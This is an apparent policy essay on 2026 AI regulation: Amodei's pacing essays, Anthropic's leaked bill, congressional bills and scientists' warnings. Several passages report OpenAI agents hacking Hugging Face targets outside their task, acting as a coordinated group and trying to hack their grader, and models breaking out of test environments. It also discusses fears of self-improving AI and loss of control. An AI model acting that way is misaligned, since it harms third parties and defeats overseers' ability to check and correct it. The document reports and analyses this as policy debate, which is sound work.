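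The best reply to Yew and Judge is that legislators can turn voluntary practices into legal duties. SB 53 and the RAISE Act did this with safety frameworks, so that a promise a company once made freely can now lead to a fine. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend this approach. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave the public exposed. Requiring companies to disclose what they know gives the state evidence for stricter rules later. (The writers include Cuéllar, who has since joined Anthropic, and one of their advisers now works at OpenAI. Those moves are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't refute it.)

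The reply depends on the state being able to verify what companies disclose, and California's law, which Anthropic supported, is weak on this point. It requires no outside audit, each company writes its own framework, and the Hugging Face hack did not trigger a mandatory report. Ziosi and colleagues accept that the state needs better ways to assess models and more information about serious incidents. Until it has them, Yew and Judge's concern about companies setting their own tests still applies to the law.

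## The 2026 calls to slow down and the response in Washington

California's and New York's laws require AI companies to publish their safety rules but let the companies write most of those rules themselves. During 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, decided that such transparency laws were no longer enough. In four essays on his personal site, he went from defending them to asking Congress to limit how fast companies improve their models.

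| Essay | What he asked for | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "The Adolescence of Technology", January | Narrow transparency laws, and no sales of advanced chips to China | Badly designed rules would cause a backlash |
| "Policy on the AI Exponential", June | Compulsory outside testing, and government power to block a model | Anthropic's Mythos model had shown that the dangers were real |
| "We Must Pace the Frontier", 12 September | Inspectors inside companies, and agreed limits on the pace of progress | AI was speeding up AI research, and agents at OpenAI had hacked another company |
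| "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", 30 November | A federal law with five parts, including a speed limit | Voluntary steps do not bind every company |

### From transparency to the power to block a model

In January Amodei still wanted modest rules, which Quartz summarized as narrow, evidence-based and boring. He named SB 53 and the RAISE Act as early templates and warned that clumsy regulation would produce "safety theater". Quartz accepted his point that the industry's incentives discourage restraint, but added that he was collecting revenue from those incentives.

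Amodei expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for huge numbers of AI systems that outperform human experts. In *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor objected that such a country would obviously build better AI. By September, the prospect of AI building better AI had become one of Amodei's main reasons for slowing down.

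In his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for binding regulation. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now wanted a system like the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. Developers would have to let a qualified outsider test any model above a threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three dangers worse. If a model failed, the government could block or reverse its release. The tester could be a public agency or a private organization that the government authorized and inspected.

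This was close to the licence Altman had proposed in 2023. In the same month, he was asking Congress not to require approval for new models.

Amodei's main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities. By describing the model as strategically important to nations, he was also advertising his own company's product, but outsiders noticed its effect too. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dated a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate to the model's announcement in April. The shift was most visible among Trump administration officials, who had dismissed national security risks from AI for months.

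Amodei overstated Anthropic's record when he wrote that it had helped to pass the RAISE Act. The company praised the act only after Governor Hochul had weakened it.

### Two reasons to slow down

In September Amodei adopted the word "pacing" for deliberately slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. This process is called recursive self-improvement. Its full form, which runs without human guidance, is the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues feared.

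The second reason was an incident in which AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face. The agents acted as a group, attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the system that was grading them. The attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same tendencies could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not blame OpenAI alone, because milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

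His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

1. Each leading company gives embedded evaluators continuing access like an employee's. These outside inspectors, from organizations such as the testing group METR, check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
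2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some kinds of agreement would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step makes the other two possible, since an agreement to slow down does little if nobody can see inside the companies. Banking regulators already place supervisors inside some banks. Amodei also admitted that Anthropic's safety reports, which run to hundreds of pages, have a built-in weakness: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, took this as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

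Amodei still thought the six-month pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense. Models of that time could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

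That is fair about laboratory research, but extra time in 2023 would also have given governments a chance to train inspectors, write standards and pass laws. Amodei complained in his June essay that AI can change completely in the several years Congress can take to act. If legislation is that slow, an early delay would have been useful even if researchers had learned nothing from it.

### The five principles of November

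On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law based on five principles.

1. Companies assess the risks of a frontier model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, they would do so each time they begin training one or using it internally.
2. Models undergo testing and audits.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside the companies.
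4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. The industry as a whole paces the frontier.

The first principle is much broader than most earlier proposals because it covers models that the public never uses. A company can run a dangerous model internally for months before selling it, and recursive self-improvement happens during this internal use.

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested that a company should wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, as VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, reported. A simple example shows what this would do. Suppose a company needs eight months to build a model, and each new model then halves the time needed for its successor, to four months, two months and one month. Four generations would take 15 months, and the next would need only two weeks. With a wait of three months after each of the first three models,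 the same four generations would take 24 months. Later ones could never arrive less than three months apart, however capable the models became. (The example ignores any progress the company makes with older models during the wait, so the true delay would be smaller.)

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days, which it described as an experiment. In the same example, that would stretch 15 months to about 16 and a half. The company also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Constantin also reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and that it was moving more than 100 staff from capability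 teams to safety and security work, after dozens had already moved.

Pausing a release protects the public from misuse but does little to address Amodei's first reason for slowing down, because Anthropic's researchers can keep using the unreleased model. The 14-day wait is the only one of the company's measures that directly restricts this internal use, and it is the mildest of them.

Amodei still called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. He argued that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large and that careful companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. His argument starts from an older claim that powerful AI is inevitable. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's statement that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", it is better to have companies focused on safety at the frontier. In the November essay,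 Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because people's choices change the odds, but he is much less open to the choice not to build it.

He also defended his "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to copy them. He conceded that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying ahead also accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers that a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's best practices are far from adequate. The two men disagree mainly about how hard it is to make superhuman AI safe. If good engineering and moderate caution are enough, a careful leader helps, but if more is needed, the leader brings the danger closer by speeding up the field.

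### Other executives and the argument over human control

Amodei's essay came out on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, and other executives made public statements within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo asking for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. Under their proposal, a company would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing the next threshold. They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

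This was a large change for both men. Altman had opposed mandatory approval in June, and Brockman had helped fund the campaign against the politician who wrote New York's safety law. A threshold that companies may not cross without proof resembles the licence of 2023, but VandeHei and Allen's account of the memo does not include an agency to judge the proof.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. A company can accept this principle with almost no change to what it does, because the principle does not specify who must do what. DeepMind did not appear to be slowing down. A day earlier, according to Constantin, it had credited self-improvement for a large gain in the performance of its Gemini models.

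The emphasis on control followed a dispute that began on 25 November, when Axios reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Axios also cited past remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, by then head of AI at Meta, publicly argued for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic. According to Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favours surrendering human free will. He distinguished between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

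Amodei's distinction is sensible for cars and governments but does not cover many cases in between. An AI that decides which experiments an AI laboratory runs is completing a task, yet full recursive self-improvement consists of such decisions. In that case, Amodei's proposed speed limit would do more to keep people in charge than a general statement about human control. Altman and Wang also had a commercial reason to publicize the views of a competitor's staff.

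### Fixed costs, a share sale and slowing down alone

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies can afford the fixed costs of audits and assessments because they sell one family of models, while the many businesses that build small custom models cannot.

Small businesses would bear these costs only if the law applied to them. In June Amodei had proposed compulsory testing only above a threshold of computing power, which a firm that adapts a small model for its customers would be unlikely to reach. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models, because people can download them and remove their safeguards. Lawmakers therefore have to choose between covering those models and sparing the firms that make them the costs Sacks describes.

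A speed limit supports a stronger argument about regulatory capture than the one Sacks made, because it could preserve the existing order of companies. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If a law capped how much any company could improve its models in a year, a company in second place could not catch up through a sudden leap. But a waiting period only for models that advance the frontier, like Anthropic's, would slow the leader and let others close the gap.

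Another objection is that the warnings are financially motivated advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading less than two weeks before the November essay, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This timing fits the objection, since warnings that serve as advertising should cluster around such moments. The essay's content fits it much less well, because Amodei told his new shareholders that the next model would be late, that some launches had slipped and that more than 100 employees were leaving capability work. He also described the remedies in detail, which an advertiser has little reason to do.

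Critics can also object that voluntary monitoring has no penalties. An embedded evaluator can report a broken promise, but nobody can fine the company for it, and the company can withdraw the evaluator's access. Amodei largely agrees. In September he committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators and asked governments to require other companies to do the same. In November he wrote that only a legal mandate could ensure that everyone complies. Until such a law exists, the arrangement depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

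Amodei's company could also slow down on its own if he thinks the race is too fast. He replied that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such a delay would halve a three-month lead, but the lead would stay the same if all competitors waited six weeks too. Musk made this argument to the governors in 2017, and it explains why an executive might sincerely want a law that makes every company slow down, even if he will not slow down alone.

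It doesn't explain how much a company should do in the meantime. Anthropic's 14-day wait is between a sixth and a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants Congress to require. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want their companies to do much more. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many of them think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. The six-week delay shows that a leading company can slow down a little by itself, but nobody has tested how much more it could slow down before losing its position.

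### Anthropic's leaked bill

The best evidence of what Anthropic wanted from Congress is a draft bill that it had been showing to lawmakers in private. Politico published the leaked text on 16 October, between the two pacing essays. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives, and found the draft much weaker in several respects.

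| Subject | What Amodei wrote in June | What the draft contained |
|---|---|---|
| Private testers | The government authorizes and inspects them | Testers can certify themselves |
| Blocking a model | The government has the power, with protections against abuse | The Commerce Department has to persuade a federal court |
| Later changes | Regulation should become tougher as new dangers appear | The department can never set standards for testers or for safe models |

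The court would have decided every question without deferring to the department or the testers. It would have had to consider the harm that a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the court would not have had to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. The draft would also have overridden the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, all of which Anthropic had supported in their final form. Hashim credited the company with good provisions on security, automated research and models that escape containment.

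Anthropic had some reason to fear arbitrary officials. The Trump administration had already targeted the company, and in June Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism. But the draft protected Anthropic from a hostile regulator by weakening the regulator's power over all companies. Interviewees had told Wei and colleagues that companies are often less supportive of regulation in private than in public, and the draft is one of the clearest examples in the six cases.

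After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Six weeks later Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also opposed weakening companies' liability for harm and said that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz, who had criticized the draft, strongly agreed with both positions. Amodei may have held these views throughout, but Anthropic added his position on state laws to its draft only after the public had seen the draft.

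### Congress and the White House, September to December

Congress was already working on AI when Amodei published his September essay. Two days earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On 14 September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. By then, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026).

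Progress was still slow. The day after the essay, Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, wondered publicly whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". On 24 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* that senators were moving towards a milder measure, under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published six principles for a law, set out in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). By 2 December, eleven weeks after the essay, VandeHei and Allen still counted no new laws and no real enforcement.

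The White House acted faster, though without a statute. On 29 September, 17 days after the essay, the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to police themselves. Amodei says the accord recommends that the whole industry take steps similar to embedded evaluators. The White House also moved that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is a small part of Amodei's third step.

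*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December the SI Force, a White House body, gave frontier developers less than four weeks, until 31 December, to hire external safety auditors. This deadline is far more concrete than the accord, but it doesn't settle who may act as an auditor or what happens after a bad audit, which were the weakest parts of Anthropic's own draft.

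Amodei probably influenced the accord. It followed his essay closely, included his most distinctive proposal and needed the consent of companies like his. Altman had agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed its direction, so the White House could ask the companies for something they had just said they would accept. This also limits what can be concluded from the accord, because the companies agreed to a voluntary version of a rule that Amodei wanted governments to impose.

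### The three bills compared with the essays

By 4 December Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, which she and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced in July. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Hashim and colleagues compare all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

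| Amodei's request | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | By independent organizations | By independent organizations | By government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes, and every release needs approval | Yes, with emergency orders to halt a model |
| Limits on the speed of progress | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, at the regulator's discretion |
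| Freedom for states to pass stronger laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system for advanced models, which Altman asked for in 2023. This goes further than the blocking power Amodei requested in June. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the pacing essays propose but differs in several ways.

Amodei wanted evaluators from outside organizations such as METR, while the SAFE AI Act would use government staff. A private organization may know more about frontier models, but a company that funds it or gives it access has some influence over it. Government inspectors avoid that problem, but an administration could use them against a company it dislikes.

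The act would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also limit what goes into developing a model, such as computing power, and require "meaningful human oversight" of the work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The passages they quote do not include Amodei's 60 to 90 days. His version would give companies a fixed rule to plan around, while the bill would let officials set a stricter limit or none at all.

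The bill also seems tougher on liability. Amodei thinks that companies should pay when they fail to take reasonable care. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers responsible for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If a model hacked a third party's server even though its developer had taken reasonable care, the developer would owe nothing under Amodei's principle but might have to pay under the bill.

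The bill's greatest weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the next Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, but Amodei feared in September 2026 that a dangerous swarm of agents might be possible within a year.

### How much came from the essays

The best direct evidence of influence comes from Schiff. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote on 13 September that Congress must heed the warnings of experts and industry executives. He called independent monitors inside AI companies, which Amodei had proposed the day before, one of the most promising suggestions. He also wrote that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years. His bill, however, relies on independent organizations to verify companies' safety, while the House bill includes the idea of putting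 government evaluators inside companies.

The September essay may also have encouraged the pacing clause in the SAFE AI Act, since Hashim and colleagues know of no earlier bill with one. The November essay came too late to have much effect on it, because Jacobs and her colleagues had published an outline on 19 November and released their draft text two days after Amodei's principles.

The essay does not appear to be the source of a phrase it shares with the bill. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for state laws, eleven days before Amodei used nearly the same words. A letter to Senate leaders from a coalition of advocacy groups, which ARI (2026) published on 16 September, had already asked for a "strong floor". The phrase is so common in arguments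 about preemption that nobody need have copied it.

The federal proposals that year changed most in how they treated state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the first version of what became the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the July bill would have set uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three proposals overrode stronger state laws. Amodei deserves little credit for this, because in October his company was still circulating a draft that overrode them.

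State laws had also helped create demand for a federal one. Companies and Republicans who disliked separate rules in California, New York and Illinois needed Congress to act, which gave supporters of stricter safety rules bargaining power. Obernolte had not signed on to the revised FRONTIER Act by early December, although Trahan was still talking to him. Dropping preemption may have made the bill harder to pass.

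The summer's incidents are a stronger rival explanation. On 23 July, seven weeks before Amodei called for pacing, two representatives introduced a bill that would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, linked the bill directly to the attack on Hugging Face. In its September letter, the coalition cited the incidents and several whistleblowers, and argued that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". Jacobs complained in November that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments. Beyer mentioned recent incidents as well as warnings from experts.

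Legislators were also thinking about voters. Transformer, the newsletter Hashim and colleagues write for, published a poll in December in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown. It also ran articles by two sponsors of AI bills. Trahan argued that Democrats could not wait until 2028 to deliver the protections voters wanted, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican sponsor of the kill switch bill, told his party that it had to address voters' worries to win.

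Congress would very likely have had serious frontier bills by December without Amodei's essays, since the FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft and the incidents would have attracted attention anyway. He more plausibly influenced two specific remedies, inspectors inside companies and limits on speed. Once the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for limits, opponents also found it harder to argue that such rules would make the industry unworkable. No bill had passed by early December, so any influence was still limited to the agenda.

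### A lawsuit that uses the warnings as evidence

On 12 November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking a judge to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite statements by company leaders that the technology could threaten humanity. Public Citizen had signed the September letter to the Senate.

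The suit asks for much more than any of the executives wanted. Amodei argues that a careful company reduces the danger, but the plaintiffs treat the danger he describes as a reason to stop his company too. Statements about what AI might do are also weaker evidence than proof of past harm, and a court may prefer to leave the question to Congress.

Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could change how executives speak. Until now, executives have risked little by issuing warnings and may have gained attention, investors or influence in Washington. If opponents can quote those warnings in court, company lawyers will have a reason to discourage new ones, even those that are sincere and useful to the public. Amodei published his second pacing essay 18 days after the groups filed their suit, which suggests that the legal risk did not deter him.

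## Warnings from independent scientists and former employees

University researchers had described most of the dangers in Amodei's and Altman's essays years earlier, and people who resigned from the two men's companies often described them more bluntly. If financial interest were the main reason for a warning, people without that interest should say something different. In this section, an independent scientist is a researcher who has no salary, equity or major funding from an AI developer when giving the warning. Few people fully meet that standard, so independence is a matter of degree.

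### One executive and two professors

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman's testimony, Amodei appeared before the same Senate subcommittee with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three testified under oath and answered many of the same questions. The table summarizes their positions, as recorded in the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

| | Amodei, Anthropic | Bengio, University of Montreal | Russell, Berkeley |
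|---|---|---|---|
| Main danger | AI that helps many more people make biological weapons | Criminals who misuse AI, and loss of control over superhuman AI | Losing control of machines more powerful than people |
| Timescale | Two to three years | A few years to a few decades for human-level AI | No date, but many researchers see human-level AI "on the horizon" |
| Main remedies | A secure chip supply, compulsory tests before release, and money for measuring risks | Licences, audits, and as much spending on safety as on capabilities | An agency, licences, a kill switch, and recall of systems that break set rules |
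| Cost to the speaker's employer | Possible delays, though Anthropic already ran such tests | Ethics reviews of university AI research | Almost none |

The three agreed on a lot, and all nodded when Senator Blumenthal asked whether companies should have to report failures. Amodei said new models should have to pass safety tests, including some by government experts, before the public could use them. This was stricter than the positions he took on SB 1047 a year later and in his January 2026 essay. His testimony at the hearing also fits poorly with his later claim that nobody knew in 2023 what form the dangers would take, since he named biological weapons and wanted restraints in place by 2025 or 2026.

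The professors' remedies would have cost companies much more. Russell argued that no government agency could match private spending on AI, which he put at roughly $10 billion a month for start-ups pursuing human-level AI. He therefore wanted a rule that would make companies spend their own money on safety. If a system defamed a real person or helped a terrorist build a weapon, its maker would have to withdraw it until the company could show that this would never happen again. Since a long recall could bankrupt a company, its managers would have a strong reason to find out how their models work. Developers of language models can't give such a guarantee, so a strict version of Russell's rule might have ended Anthropic's business. Amodei accepted recalls as a backup for dangers that tests had missed.

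Bengio wanted the world to spend at least as much on safety as on making AI more capable. That would have meant about $120 billion a year, based on Russell's figure. He also thought the laboratories developing defences against rogue AI should not be run for profit, so that making money would not compete with protecting people.

Amodei's first recommendation was to secure the chip supply chain so that America could keep its lead. Russell, who had visited Chinese laboratories a month earlier, thought Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China and described most Chinese systems as inferior copies. His view was less useful to an American AI company than Amodei's, but it looks less accurate now that the gap between the two countries has narrowed a great deal.

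Bengio also forecast more carefully than Amodei. When Blumenthal suggested that all the witnesses thought superhuman AI was perhaps only a couple of years away, Amodei replied that truly autonomous models might not take much longer than the two to three years he expected for biological risks. Bengio said it might take a few years but "could also be a couple of decades".

Senator Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's investment in Anthropic, and Amodei agreed that reports of $300 million for at least a tenth of the company sounded broadly correct. Bengio told the senators that academics are a good, though imperfect, yardstick because many have no commercial ties and need to protect their reputations. He and Russell had an interest too, since both recommended more money for research like their own, but a possible grant is worth much less to a professor than a stake in Anthropic is to its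 chief executive. Bengio had supported open-source software throughout his career, but he asked governments to stop companies from releasing more large models for anyone to download.

### Three statements and who signed them

Scientists and executives have also signed some of the same public statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, organized the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety organized the statement on extinction.

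| Text | Demand | Scientists who signed | Executives | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pause Giant AI Experiments", March 2023 | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell | Musk and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI signed; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not | No leading company paused |
| "Statement on AI Risk", May 2023 | None beyond making the risk of extinction a global priority | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Suleyman signed | Political leaders quoted it |
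| "Statement on Superintelligence", October 2025 | Prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it | Bengio, Hinton, Russell | The heads of the leading AI companies did not sign | No country has passed a ban |

The heads of the three leading laboratories signed only the 2023 extinction statement, which committed them to no action. Musk is a partial exception because he signed the pause letter, but he had registered xAI 13 days before the letter's date, and a pause would have held back his competitors while he hired staff. Suleyman signed the 2023 statement, which addressed extinction in general. Two weeks after the 2025 statement appeared, he announced a team at Microsoft to build superintelligence.

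A one-sentence statement that proposes no policy will attract more signatories of every kind, so self-interest is not the only explanation. Hinton did not sign the pause letter either, and thought a pause was unrealistic. But by 2025 he, Bengio and Russell were willing to support a prohibition. In late 2026, Altman and Amodei proposed limits on progress, but neither asked for a ban.

The sentence about extinction had the most visible political effect of the three texts. Ursula von der Leyen read it aloud in September 2023, in a speech that also called for an international panel on AI. The executives' signatures very likely helped, since politicians could no longer dismiss the idea as a few academics' worry. Critics of the companies have cited those signatures ever since.

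### Hinton's departure and Bengio's work since 2023

In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's AI, left a senior post at Google, which had bought his start-up for $44 million in 2013. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how his words would affect the company. He was 75, and retirement was also one of his reasons. He said Google had acted very responsibly, so resentment is an unlikely motive. He later put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10 to 20 percent, an estimate based on judgement rather than calculation.

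Bengio's largest contribution to policy is the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit. It summarizes the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them, but makes no policy recommendations. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with more than 100 contributing experts. Thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the OECD nominated members of an advisory panel. Governments and companies could comment on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided the content. They have more freedom than the UN's climate scientists, who need governments to approve their summaries for policymakers line by line.

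The report generally describes disagreements without forcing a consensus. The first edition, for example, said that some experts find loss of control implausible, some think it likely, and some consider it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This approach makes the report more trustworthy than an executive's essay but also easier to ignore, because a minister cannot cite it as proof that AI will or will not escape control.

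Governments have used the International AI Safety Report mainly as a reference. The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, whose advice led to the state's SB 53, cited it in 2025. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from a conference backed by Singapore's government, built on it the same year. These citations do not prove that the safety report changed anyone's mind. The United States supported its first edition but declined to support the second.

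Bengio had a more direct influence in Europe. He chaired one of the groups of independent scientists and lawyers that drafted the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies commented on the drafts. The code tells developers of the most powerful models how to meet their legal duties to assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

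Bengio's main technical proposal is "Scientist AI", which he is developing at LawZero, a non-profit he founded in June 2025. Unlike the goal-pursuing agents most companies are building, the system would have no goals and would only estimate how likely a statement is to be true. Before an agent acted, the system could estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if that probability was too high. The proposal depends on training a very capable system that really has no goals, which nobody has yet done.

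By October 2026, the idea of regulating AI like other dangerous technologies had spread well beyond executives. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) described a Financial Times article in which one of the "godfathers of AI" compared AI with medicine, aviation and nuclear energy. Rao added that the White House showed little interest in the calls for regulation.

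### Scientists who reject the emphasis on extinction

Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender object to the warnings of Hinton and Bengio as well as executives' warnings. Gebru is a computer scientist who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the dangers of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote the paper with her and others, including Margaret Mitchell, whom Google fired in February 2021.

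"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that a language model strings words together according to patterns in its training data, without any reference to their meaning. Readers supply the meaning themselves and then imagine a mind behind the text. If this is right, predictions that such a program will develop its own aims are based on a mistake. The paper instead lists harms that people and companies cause. Models repeat the prejudices in their training data, large training runs use a great deal of energy, and datasets have become too big for anyone to check.

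The organizers of the pause letter cited this paper in their first footnote. Gebru, Bender, Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who wrote it, were annoyed and replied that the letter was about imaginary "digital minds" when companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They think talk of powerful machines makes the technology seem responsible for its owners' actions. They asked governments to require companies to label synthetic media and document their training data and models, and they wanted companies to be responsible for showing that their products are safe.

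Their view of what language models can do has become much harder to defend. In 2026 OpenAI's agents chose targets outside their task and broke into Hugging Face, where Mitchell worked when she testified to the Senate in 2024. Software can do that kind of damage whether or not it understands anything. Their point about responsibility still holds, and the hack supports it, because OpenAI decided to build and run those agents. Their list of harms also does not depend on forecasts. At the July 2023 hearing, Hawley raised reports that Kenyan workers had earned between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour on average for filtering violent and abusive text for ChatGPT.

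Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, accept that AI may eventually matter as much as electricity, but in their April 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" they dispute how quickly that will happen and how much control people will lose. They separate progress into inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. They argue that even if invention is fast, adoption is slow because organizations have to change how they work and because mistakes in hospitals or courts can do serious harm. Factories needed about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings around them.

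They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do harm only if people give it access to money, machines or other computers. Engineers have many ways to limit that access, including audits, monitoring, narrow permissions and automatic shut-offs, and companies have commercial reasons to use them. The writers expect more human work to consist of supervising AI as it takes over more tasks.

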